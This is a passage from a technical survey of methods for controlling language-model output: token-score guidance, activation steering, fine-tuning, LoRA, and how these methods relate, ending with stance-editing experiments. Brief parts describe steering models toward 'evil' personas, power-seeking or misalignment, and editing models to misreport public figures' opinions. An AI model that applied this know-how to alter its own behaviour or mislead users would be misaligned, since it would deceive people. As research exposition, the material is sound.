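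The subtraction could greatly boost a nonsensical token to which every model assigns a low probability, just because the anti-expert's probability for it is even lower than the expert's. DExperts avoids this by first keeping only the base model's most probable tokens, which in these experiments were those that together make up 90 percent of the probability.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, the oldest of the four methods, which changes activations rather than scores. PPLM starts from a word list or a small classifier for the desired attribute. Before each new token, it calculates how to change the vectors that attention heads have stored for earlier tokens so that the attribute becomes more likely. It moves the vectors slightly in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times, and runs the model again to choose the token. Without safeguards,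 this soon produces text that satisfies the classifier but makes little sense, so PPLM penalises departures from the original model's predictions and mixes the new probabilities with the original ones.

Researchers developed all four methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with at most 1.5 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions. Newer papers mostly use them as baselines, as An, Park and colleagues (2026) do in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*. Their method, SWAI, needs no second model. It counts how often each token occurs in texts with and without the attribute, converts the two frequencies into a log-odds score, and divides that score by its standard error so that rare tokens do not get extreme values. For reading level, "people" and "very" score high for elementary texts, and "which" and "rather" score high for advanced ones.

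At each step, SWAI takes the 100 most probable tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest values in the table. This makes each favoured token about 4.5 times as likely relative to the others. Half the candidates get the bonus even when few of them suit the goal. In the politeness test, 28 to 36 percent of the favoured tokens were not in the table. The table's values still matter, since shuffling them among the tokens made Llama base models of 1 and 8 billion parameters hit the requested reading level 28 to 46 percentage points less often.

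SWAI uses a fixed table, so it cannot take context into account. Both sides of a debate on taxes use the word "taxes", and "good" can begin a negative phrase such as "good for nobody". SWAI should therefore suit reading level and politeness better than stance, which An and colleagues did not test.

### Why token-by-token control can miss the goal

As with edits, making "Yes" more probable is not enough, because the answer could continue "Yes, in theory, but it would drive investment away". Giving individual words a bonus can also cause repetition. Yang and Klein tested a simple control method that added a fixed bonus to every word on a topic list. The output often repeated those words, and human raters gave its fluency 2.50 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE.

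A control that always enforces its rule can still distort how often a model writes each permitted text. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) illustrates this with a model that writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a rule that exactly one digit must be 1. The model gives the three valid texts, 001, 010 and 100, equal probability, so each should appear a third of the time. Suppose the control only blocks digits that would make a valid text impossible. The first digit can still be 0 or 1, so each appears half the time. After a first digit of 1, the other two must be 0, so 100 appears half the time, and 001 and 010 appear a quarter of the time each.

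Bayes' rule, which FUDGE uses, corrects this if the classifier's estimates are exact. After an initial 0, two of the four possible endings are valid, so the probability of success is 1/2. After an initial 1, one of the four is valid, so the probability is 1/4. Multiplying each by the model's probability of 1/2 for that first digit and rescaling gives 2/3 for 0 and 1/3 for 1. Each of the three valid texts then appears a third of the time.

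Exact estimates are infeasible for real text because, as *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) explains, they require a sum over all possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of just 20 tokens. FUDGE replaces the sum with its classifier's estimate. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) points out that an off-the-shelf classifier is unsuitable for this because it has learned to judge complete texts, not to predict how unfinished ones will end. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) instead approximates the language model with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model for which the sum is feasible to compute.

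Errors in these estimates carry over from one token to the next. When output must follow a strict format, token-by-token control can favour openings that are easy to continue over ones that lead to the right answer, according to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026). Varying the control strength during generation may reduce these problems. *ECO Decoding* (2025) adjusts it at every token according to how uncertain the language model and the classifier are.

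### Building and applying a steering vector

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations before the model converts them into scores. Later layers process this change together with the rest of the context, so the same vector can lead to different words in different sentences.

The usual way to build a steering vector, which *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) sets out, starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, one response shows the behaviour and the other does not. The model processes both, and a program records the activations a⁺ and a⁻ at a chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference over all N pairs:

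v = (1/N) Σ (a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ)

Suppose activations had only two dimensions and averaged (3, 1) for answers in favour of the tax and (1, 2) for answers against it. Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (2, −1). With a control strength of 0.5, adding 0.5v to an activation of (0, 2) changes it to (1, 1.5). A negative strength pushes the activation towards opposition to the tax.

Versions of the method differ in how many pairs they use and where they add the vector. Activation Addition uses one pair and adds the vector at one token position. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced the more common version, CAA, which averages over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise and adds the vector at every position after the prompt. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts the outputs of individual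 attention heads to make answers more truthful.

Averaging cancels differences that vary from pair to pair, but not those that recur. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sets of texts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended concept. If most of the answers in favour of the tax are longer than those against it, the vector will partly encode length.

The layer and the strength also need tuning. Researchers typically choose the layer by testing candidates on held-out examples, according to *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026). A fixed strength does not transfer well between layers or models, because activation vectors are much longer in some than in others. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore scales the steering vector to length 1 and multiplies it by a fraction of the current activation's length.

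*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA also ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. If one prompt's activation has a component of 1 along the refusal direction and another's has 5, adding 4 takes them to 5 and 9. A strength that is just enough for the first prompt may be far too much for the second.

### Learned vectors and gates

A difference of means describes how activations differ when the model reads two kinds of text, but adding that difference does not necessarily make the model write the intended kind. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) reports such mismatches and trains the vector instead. An optimiser adjusts the vector to make the target response more probable and the opposite response less probable, while the model's weights stay frozen. This method optimises directly for what the model writes, but it requires gradients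 and a training run for each behaviour.

Another change is to make the strength depend on the input. *GAPS* (2026) expresses this with a gate g, a number between 0 and 1 that the method calculates from the current activation h:

h′ = h + α g(h) v

Fixing g at 1 gives ordinary steering. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), uses an on/off gate. A refusal vector alone makes a model refuse everything, so CAST builds a second vector to detect a condition, such as a harmful request. If the prompt's activations match the condition, CAST adds the refusal vector at every later step; otherwise it does nothing. GAPS gives each component of the activation its own gate. It steers only components that distinguish the unwanted concept from the wanted one, and only while their current values resemble the unwanted concept more than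 the wanted one.

Gates can also remove the need to search for a layer to steer. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) steers at every layer and trains a small gate for each, while the model and the steering directions stay frozen.

The uncertainty-based gates in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) measure the model's uncertainty using the next-token probabilities from the previous step. The current step's probabilities are not available until the last layer has finished, and steering happens before that, so using them would require running the model twice for each token.

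Steering can be combined with token-score control. *SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) first adds a vector computed from examples of safe answers to harmful questions, then lowers the scores of tokens favoured by a model fine-tuned to give harmful answers. Anyone who uses the method has to build and store that harmful model.

### What fine-tuning optimises

Fine-tuning works like the original training. A program calculates a loss on some examples, works out how each trainable weight affects that loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The main forms of fine-tuning use different losses.

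Supervised fine-tuning uses requests x with model answers y, and minimises

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to each correct token. In the tax example, "Yes" has a probability of 0.09, so an answer that starts with "Yes" has a loss of 2.41 on that token. Gradient descent pushes the scores of "No", "Perhaps" and "Yes" in the proportions −0.67, −0.24 and +0.91. This resembles the adjustments in token-score control, but training can change the scores only through the weights, and the same weights help to produce the scores for every other request.

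Reinforcement learning from human feedback judges complete answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to give each answer a number r such that

P(people prefer y⁺ to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to increase the average of

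r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π₀ is the model before this training. The second term penalises drift from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Another language model can supply the comparisons instead of people.

The best possible result has a simple form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

This is the token-score rule applied to whole answers, with the reward in place of s and 1/β as the control strength. Suppose the three words in the first table were complete answers with rewards of −1, 0 and 1. A β of 1 would make them equally likely, and a β of 0.5 would reverse their order. Because the reward applies to the whole answer, "Yes, in theory, but…" would receive no separate reward for its first word. Training only approximates this optimum, and the reward model can mispredict which answers people prefer.

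Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for r gives β log(π*/π₀) plus a term that is the same for all answers to a request. That term cancels when two answers are compared, which leaves a loss that depends only on the language model:

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x))])

At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the bracket becomes log 4, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer became half as likely and the other an eighth as likely. DPO can therefore make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other while making both less likely, which leaves the model more likely to write answers that nobody compared.

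### LoRA

LoRA works with any of these losses. Its low-rank addition to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they have 65,536 trainable weights, 0.4 percent as many as W. For an input x, the addition changes the output by B(Ax). A measures x along 8 directions, and B turns the 8 measurements into that change.

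A rank-one addition to a weight matrix has the same form as a ROME or Steer2Edit update. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes it as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

LoRA's low rank limits the form of each matrix's change but does not limit the range of behaviour that the change affects. Engineers usually apply LoRA to many matrices, and every request passes through all of them.

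### Why narrow training data can have broad effects

The supervised loss covers only the training examples and contains no term for anything else. A small step that makes answer A more probable changes the log-probability of an unrelated answer B by approximately

η ∇log π(A) · ∇log π(B)

where η is the step size and each ∇ is a gradient, the list of how strongly every trainable weight affects that answer. This is the overlap problem from ROME again, with gradients in place of keys. Two answers can have no words in common and still overlap strongly if they depend on the same weights. ROME uses statistics from ordinary text to reduce the overlap, while plain supervised fine-tuning does nothing about it. The drift penalty in reinforcement learning helps, but only on the kinds of request that occur in training.

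Training examples also rarely isolate one behaviour. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on fewer than 5,000 positive film reviews to make them write positively. The models did, but they also tended to turn every text towards films. Krause and colleagues found the same problem with their own review-trained model, which tended to turn unrelated prompts into film reviews. When they used that model only to guide GPT-2, they could control the tone of texts on a wide range of subjects.

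A fine-tuned model can also pick up unwanted features of its training data that are subtler than topic. Yang and Klein fine-tuned GPT-2 on text that GPT-2 had written, so that the training data would match the model's usual output. The fine-tuned model was more repetitive than the original. They suggest that training amplified the repetition already in machine-written text.

Even clean fine-tuning examples, like a single edit, don't specify how far the change should spread. If earlier training linked support for higher taxes on the wealthy with other left-wing positions, shifting the model to the left on every issue may take smaller changes to the weights than shifting it on this tax alone, and fine-tuning may produce the broader shift first. Developers can reduce this risk by adding examples of what should stay the same, such as balanced answers on rent control, but they have to guess where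 the change might spread.

### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | Preparation | Extra work while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Next-token scores | Train a classifier on beginnings of texts | Classify up to 200 candidates per token |
| GeDi | Next-token scores | Train a small two-mode model | Two passes through the small model per token |
| DExperts | Next-token scores | Fine-tune an expert and an anti-expert | One pass through each per token |
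| SWAI | Next-token scores | Count tokens in labelled texts | Look up the candidates in a table |
| PPLM | Activations and gradients | Make a word list or train a small classifier | Usually 3 to 10 gradient steps per token |
| Difference-of-means steering | Activations | Run contrasting texts through the model | One vector addition per token and steered layer |
| Learned steering vector | Activations and gradients | Train the vector on pairs of answers | The same |
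| Supervised fine-tuning | Weights | Train on example answers | None |
| DPO | Weights | Train on pairs of answers, with the original model for comparison | None |
| Reinforcement learning from feedback | Weights | Collect comparisons, train a reward model, then generate and score many answers | None |

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but a company with a closed model can run the training for customers without releasing the weights. Token-score control can also work on a closed model if the service returns next-token probabilities. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada, an OpenAI model whose weights they did not have, through a service that returned the 100 highest token probabilities at each step. If a second model is used to guide the first, both must divide text into the same tokens.

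Liu and colleagues also timed several methods on one graphics processor. GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, took 0.094 seconds to write 20 tokens. DExperts took between 0.186 and 0.334 seconds, depending on the size of the expert and anti-expert. GeDi took 0.276 seconds, and PPLM took 25.39 seconds, about 270 times as long as the model alone. A guide adds proportionally less time as the main model grows. Krause and colleagues found that GeDi added only 58 percent to the time per token for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL.

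Fine-tuning takes more time up front but doesn't slow generation afterwards. On the same type of processor, Liu and colleagues needed 14 hours and 35 minutes to fine-tune GPT-2 Large on their harmless comments. Training a small expert and anti-expert took about 3 hours in total, but using them added 0.092 seconds for every 20 tokens generated. At those speeds, the small models save time overall until the system has generated about 9 million tokens. After that, the fine-tuned model takes less time overall, although in these tests it was also much less effective at avoiding toxic text.

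## When an edit, a steering vector and a fine-tune are the same change

Parameter editing, fine-tuning and activation steering act in different places, but they all change the vectors that pass through the model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this fact to write the methods as one formula. A typical step inside a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and may add a fixed vector b, the bias. With control, the output becomes

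output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

The output shifts by m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb, where ΔW is a change to the matrix, Δb is a change to the bias, and m₁ and m₂ are control strengths.

Fine-tuning a layer can change both its weights (ΔW) and its bias (Δb). LoRA and ROME change only the weights. Activation steering is equivalent to changing only the bias, with the steering vector as Δb. Adding a fixed list of bonuses to token scores is also equivalent to adding a bias, in this case to the output of the matrix that produces the scores. GeDi and DExperts can't be written as fixed changes to a layer's weights or bias, because their adjustments come from other models that read the whole text.

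A weight change shifts different inputs by different amounts, while a constant vector shifts them all alike. Suppose W returns every input unchanged, b is zero and both strengths are 1. Let the steering vector be (0, 1), and let ΔW = [[0, 0], [1, 0]], which adds the input's first component to the output's second:

| Input | Original output | Output with the vector | Output with the weight change |
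|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 3) | (3, 5) |

The two changes have the same effect on the input (1, 2), so a test using only similar inputs could not distinguish them. An input of (0, 2) would separate them again, since the weight change would have no effect on it.

A steering vector's effect is the same for every request only at the point where it is added. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that a vector added to the residual stream changes the inputs to both attention and the feed-forward blocks, whose outputs also depend on the request.

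### What fits into a weight matrix

A steering vector adds a constant offset, which can be absorbed into a bias but not into a weight matrix. To absorb the vector (0, 1), a matrix would have to produce (0, 1) from every input, but any matrix turns an input of zero into zero. A bias can absorb it because a bias is added whatever the input. So Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) are right to write in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", and Xu and colleagues are also right to treat the same offset as a change to the bias. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares a steering vector to BitFit, a form of fine-tuning that trains only biases.

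Many models, including Llama, leave out most bias terms, so an engineer may have to add one. A permanent bias also acts on every token, including those in the prompt, whereas CAA adds its vector only after the prompt. The bias and the steering vector are therefore exactly equivalent only if the vector is added at every token.

Removing or amplifying a direction is different, because the size of the change depends on what is already there. The edit that Xu and Sheng use for style is of this kind. If a matrix W turns an input z into an output o, and d is a direction of length 1, then

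o + a d(d·o) = (W + a d dᵀW)z

The expression in brackets is another matrix, so an engineer can save it in place of W. Setting a to −1 removes the direction. If the output o is (3, 4) and the direction d is (1, 0), removal gives (0, 4), and amplification with a = 0.5 gives (4.5, 4). An output of (0, 4) stays the same in both cases. Glass and colleagues note that amplification therefore cannot introduce an absent feature, although adding a constant vector can.

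To keep a direction d out of the residual stream entirely, the edit has to cover every matrix that writes to it. These are the token embedding, attention output and second feed-forward matrices. The stream is the sum of what they write, so if none of them writes along d, the stream has no component along d.

The same reasoning applies to matrices that read from the stream. If a steering method shifts x by Sx, where S is a matrix, the next matrix W computes W(x + Sx) = (W + WS)x. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) proves that, for a method that steers many features at once, a restricted LoRA-style update to the later matrices can reproduce the shift if it is approximately linear in the activation.

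### How closely steering can imitate a fine-tune

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare the two kinds of change inside a feed-forward block. In its simplest form, the block computes y = W₂φ(W₁h), where φ is a non-linear function. For small changes, the output moves by approximately

- W₂D W₁Δh, if steering shifts the block's input by Δh
- W₂D(ΔW₁)h + (ΔW₂)φ(W₁h), if fine-tuning changes both matrices

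D contains the slopes of φ at the current input. The two results have the same form except for the last term, which comes from changing W₂. Steering after the block can produce this term, which is missing when steering before the block. Adila and colleagues derive the same result for the gated blocks that most current models use.

This equivalence is first-order, meaning that it ignores errors that grow with the square of the change, so it can fail when the change is large. It also requires a shift Δh that can vary with h, which rules out a constant vector. Even then, because W₁ normally has more rows than columns, there may be no Δh for which W₁Δh equals (ΔW₁)h.

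If the shift can be any function of the input, it can trivially reproduce fine-tuning by adding the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations. Adila and colleagues tested whether a simple function comes close. They trained a small low-rank function at every layer, placed after the attention and feed-forward outputs have joined the residual stream. They tested four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on six reasoning and question-answering tasks. Average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with at most 0.04 percent as many trained parameters. With one constant vector per layer instead, it was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. Similar accuracy does not establish that the models changed in the same way, and the researchers did not examine side effects broadly.

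They also prove that steering and fine-tuning can each make changes the other cannot. Suppose a block outputs x + F(x), where F(x) equals x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Inputs of −1 and 1 give outputs of −1 and 2, and the goal is to get −2 and 2 instead. Fine-tuning the matrix after F only rescales F(x), so it cannot change the output for −1. Steering that multiplies the block's output by 2 gives −2 and 4. With both methods, fine-tuning can set the F(x) term to zero and steering can double the result, which gives −2 and 2. The limit on fine-tuning disappears if training can also change F.

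In real models, the two kinds of change overlap a good deal. When Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA and a steering function together in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the two produced strongly aligned shifts. Forcing the shifts to be perpendicular sometimes helped, raising Gemma-3-1B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 22.8 to 24.4 percent.

#### Attention updates

Attention heads show more clearly when a weight update acts like a steering vector. Each head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens to set each token's attention weight. It then sums the tokens' value vectors using those weights, and an output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* analyses rank-one updates to the head's matrices in linear attention, a simplified version without the softmax.

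A rank-one update to the value or output matrix shifts the residual stream along one fixed direction, and only the size of the shift depends on the input.

Updates to the query or key matrix change which tokens the head attends to, so the direction of the shift depends on the text. Suppose such an update moves 0.2 of the attention weight from one token to another. If the tokens contribute (0, 1) and (1, 0), the output shifts by 0.2 × (1, 0) − 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.2, −0.2). If they contribute (1, 1) and (1, 0), it shifts by (0, −0.2). In experiments, query and key updates needed larger weight changes for comparable effects on behaviour. They still contributed meaningfully when training could change all the attention matrices, so a full fine-tune is unlikely to reduce to one fixed direction.

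#### Turning fine-tunes into vectors

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, measured how much of a fine-tune's effect remains after converting it into a constant vector. They multiplied a LoRA by a strength s, calculated how fast the activations change as s rises from zero, and averaged this rate over many prompts to get the vector. The conversion introduces two errors, because activations do not change linearly with s and averaging discards the differences between prompts. They prove upper bounds on both errors in terms of the activations' second derivatives, which measure the curvature of the response.

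One study trained LoRAs for three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) on three models of up to 7 billion parameters. On average across single styles and combinations, the merged LoRAs produced the requested styles 78.2 percent of the time, and steering vectors made from them did so 42.6 percent of the time. The best of five existing steering methods reached 30.3 percent. A merging procedure designed to reduce errors raised the vectors' score to 46.4 percent.

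The comparison probably overstates the loss from conversion, because the LoRAs acted at every layer and the vectors at only one. The loss also varied by style. Replacing the LoRAs with vectors lowered the rate of bullet points from 94.3 to 63.5 percent and the rate of analogies from 74.2 to 20.2 percent. An analogy has to suit the question, which may be why a constant shift reproduces so little of that behaviour.

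### Preference and utility

To compare methods on a common scale, Xu and colleagues separate a model's preference for a behaviour from its utility, meaning its ability to give a coherent, relevant answer at all. They take two answers to the same request, A⁺ with the behaviour and A⁻ with its opposite, and split each probability into two factors:

P(A⁺) = P(u) P(+) and P(A⁻) = P(u) P(−), with P(+) + P(−) = 1

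P(u) stands for success at the task, and P(+) and P(−) for the preference between the two sides. Both measures are log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by the probability of the alternative:

preference log-odds = log [P(A⁺) / P(A⁻)]

utility log-odds = log [(P(A⁺) + P(A⁻)) / (1 − P(A⁺) − P(A⁻))]

The bracket in the DPO loss is the change in preference log-odds since the start of training. For the question about taxing the wealthy, the numbers might be:

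| | P(supportive answer) | P(opposing answer) | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before control | 0.02 | 0.08 | −1.39 | −2.20 |
| After control | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1.10 | −2.44 |

Control has reversed the preference between the two answers. It has also slightly reduced utility, because their total probability has fallen from 0.10 to 0.08.

The preference measure is sound for a given pair of answers, but the utility measure is weaker. Any two probabilities can be split into these factors, so the assumption is that their sum measures competence. Probability given to a good third answer lowers the measured utility just as probability given to nonsense does. Long answers also have tiny probabilities (about one in a million for 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each), so Xu and colleagues sometimes average the loss over tokens. The resulting values are no longer probabilities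 of whole answers and can add up to more than 1. When they do, the utility formula is undefined.

The study used these measures to compare single-layer weight updates, LoRA and steering vectors in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, testing psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench. All three methods produced similar curves. Preference rose almost linearly at low control strength, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined before levelling off. Because every intervention acted on a single layer, the curves may not describe a fine-tune of the whole model.

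How researchers computed a change mattered more than the form it took. On the AxBench concepts in Gemma, weight updates, LoRA and vectors were all trained with the same preference objective. Their combined scores for concept, instruction-following and fluency were 1.64, 1.65 and 1.56 out of 2, respectively. A vector computed as a difference of means scored 1.06. The test set had only eight examples per concept, so the small gaps between the trained methods mean little.

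When a model writes its own answers, stronger steering can quickly make them incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model than most in this field. All 313 answers passed a coherence check at a strength of 1, but only 63 passed at 3 and 4 at 5.

### Does strong control push activations out of range?

Activations from ordinary text seem to occupy a small part of the space of possible vectors, which researchers often picture as a curved surface, or manifold. A common explanation for the loss of utility is that strong control pushes activations off this surface, into regions that later layers were not trained to handle. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), for example, attributes repetitive text under strong steering to this effect.

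Xu and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. They assume that ordinary activations lie on or near a manifold, that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it is from the manifold, and that stronger control increases the distance on average. They also assume that this process dominates the loss of ability. A function D(m) describes how much reliability remains at strength m:

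D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)⁻ᵖ

preference log-odds = (αm + β)D(m) + c

utility log-odds = β′D(m) + c′

The numbers m₀, L and p can differ between positive and negative strengths. Xu and colleagues chose this shape for D because it is smooth and convenient, then fitted its parameters to the measured curves. R² was above 0.95 in most cases (1 is a perfect fit).

Close fits are weak evidence here because the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers and the fits use no measured distance from any manifold. At high strength, αmD(m) scales roughly as m¹⁻²ᵖ, so it keeps rising if p is below 0.5, levels off at 0.5 and falls back above 0.5. The formula can therefore match a curve that levels off without predicting that it will. Xu and colleagues also refitted the curves on test data, which shows that the shape is flexible enough to describe new data but not that the original fit predicted them.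 In some cases utility peaked slightly away from zero strength. They suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the utility manifold, which is in some tension with the assumption that ordinary activations lie on or near it.

#### An explanation without a manifold

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive similar behaviour from the softmax alone. In their simplified model, steering adds αM to each token's score, where M measures how strongly the token is associated with the target concept. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0 and M values of 0, 1 and 2:

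| Control strength α | Token with M = 0 | Token with M = 1 | Token with M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

As α grows, the middle token becomes more likely and then less likely, even though steering favours it over the token with M = 0. As α grows further, the token with the highest M gets nearly all the probability. A model in that state would repeat itself, even though the calculation doesn't involve a manifold.

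Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted patterns in eleven language models. In their proofs, however, they assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens, that each context contains only one concept and that training was perfect. They acknowledge that real contexts and concepts do not fit these assumptions.

Normalisation may also make the curves level off. Most transformers rescale the running activation vector to a standard length before each block. Adding a strong steering vector (100, 0) to an activation of (3, 4) gives (103, 4), which rescales to about (0.999, 0.039). Almost nothing of the original request remains, so strengthening the vector further changes little.

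#### Evidence from moving activations back

Fitted curves cannot show which of these explanations is right, but experiments that correct steered activations come closer. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models to turn noise into realistic activations, using a billion activations from Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. After steering, they added noise to the activation and used the diffusion model to remove it, which should move the activation back towards the manifold while keeping the intended concept.

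Correcting the steered activations with a diffusion model made the text more fluent at the same level of concept expression, so the gain did not come simply from weaker steering. When the 8-billion-parameter model was steered towards an "evil" persona, corrected text at a steering strength of 3 was as fluent as uncorrected text at 2. Better-trained diffusion models also gave larger improvements in a sentiment test. These results support the manifold explanation, but the correction may also change an activation's length or restore information about the request, and either could improve fluency.

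*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that, across seven models, classifiers could detect concepts from an activation's direction almost as well as from the whole vector, while classifiers given only its length did little better than chance. Ordinary steering changes both direction and length, so some of its side effects may come from a change in length that does nothing to express the concept.

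Two other papers fit curved paths through activations and steer along them. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), the tasks include questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along the curve moved the answers through their natural order, while steering in a straight line strayed far from it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also found that curved paths kept next-token predictions closer to a target distribution. Weekdays and numbers have an obvious order, but a stance or a refusal may not have such a simple curve.

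The region that a model handles well may not be one smooth surface either. According to *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), activations sit in basins, regions where the model corrects small disturbances, and steering may work by moving them from one basin to another. In an experiment that steered English text towards Chinese, setting the strength separately for each activation so that it landed in a basin worked better than using one tuned strength for all. On this view, a change that stops between basins can fail even if a larger one that reaches the right basin would be harmless.

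A sharper test of the manifold explanation would first measure how far activations are from typical ones, then use that distance to predict the loss of utility. If two vectors have the same length and change preference equally, the one that moves activations off the manifold should reduce utility more than the one that keeps them close to it. The explanation would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if both reduced utility equally, or if activations that stayed on the manifold produced equally broken text.

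### Is steering a separate kind of adaptation?

Ostermann and colleagues accept that steering, like fine-tuning and prompting, is a way to adapt a model, but argue that it is a distinct kind. They describe the weights as defining a landscape of possible behaviours, which fine-tuning reshapes, while steering changes the path through it. They recommend weight changes for behaviour that should be global and persistent, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on context. They call their ratings of the methods "indicative rather than definitive".

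The unified formula is consistent with this view, because it describes what happens in one layer during one step, not when the change applies or who controls it. Unlike a permanent bias, a steering vector can start halfway through an answer, differ between users, or depend on a condition in the prompt, as in CAST.

Reversibility distinguishes steering less clearly, since a LoRA kept as a separate file can also be switched off. Ostermann and colleagues describe such methods as modular and non-persistent. The practical advantage of steering is that switching it on or off for a single request takes almost no work.

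Their claim that steering is highly specific is harder to reconcile with the formula. While a constant vector is active, it shifts every input at its layer by the same amount, whereas a weight change can affect some inputs and not others. Ostermann and colleagues also warn that a vector can affect unrelated behaviours when the model represents several concepts in overlapping directions. A developer who wants to change answers about one tax but not about rent control therefore needs either a gate that detects the subject or a weight change whose effect depends on it.

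## Experiments on stance

Only Cao and colleagues have run parameter editing, fine-tuning and activation steering through the same test of stance. Their experiment covers the stances a model attributes to other people. Researchers studying the stances a model takes itself have mostly examined steering and fine-tuning separately.

### Changing what a model reports about others

Cao and colleagues' benchmark, Factual Opinion Editing with Evidence (FOE), uses the positions of American public figures from OnTheIssues, a website that infers them from speeches, votes and policy decisions. They kept only the positions that the models already reported correctly, which left 2,178 opinions of 261 people on 19 kinds of issue. Each edit is meant to make the model report the opposite of one opinion, for example that Kamala Harris opposes higher taxes on the wealthy.

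They tried eight methods on Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

- ROME
- four kinds of fine-tuning: FT-M, which trains a single layer; LoRA; AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that concentrates on the parameters most important to the task; and DPO
- three steering methods: ActAdd (Activation Addition), CAA, and BiPO, which trains its vector

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 2. A score of 1 means the answer takes the target stance without consistent, sourced evidence, and a 2 means it takes the stance and provides such evidence. GPT-4.1 was instructed to ignore whether the evidence was true. Members of the research team checked 200 edits by hand and agreed with every score GPT-4.1 had given to ROME and FT-M.

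These are the results for Llama 3.1. In the last two columns the target is the original opinion, so a high score means the edit left other opinions unchanged.

| Method | Edited question (0–2) | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after reasoning | After a challenge (0–2) | Same person, other issues (0–2) | Other people, same issue (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.02 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
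| ROME | 0.99 | 94.5% | 33.0% | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 60.6% | 1.0% | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CAA | 0.25 | 52.2% | 14.1% | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| BiPO | 0.54 | 7.4% | 13.1% | 0.13 | 1.26 | 1.09 |

#### What the weight changes did

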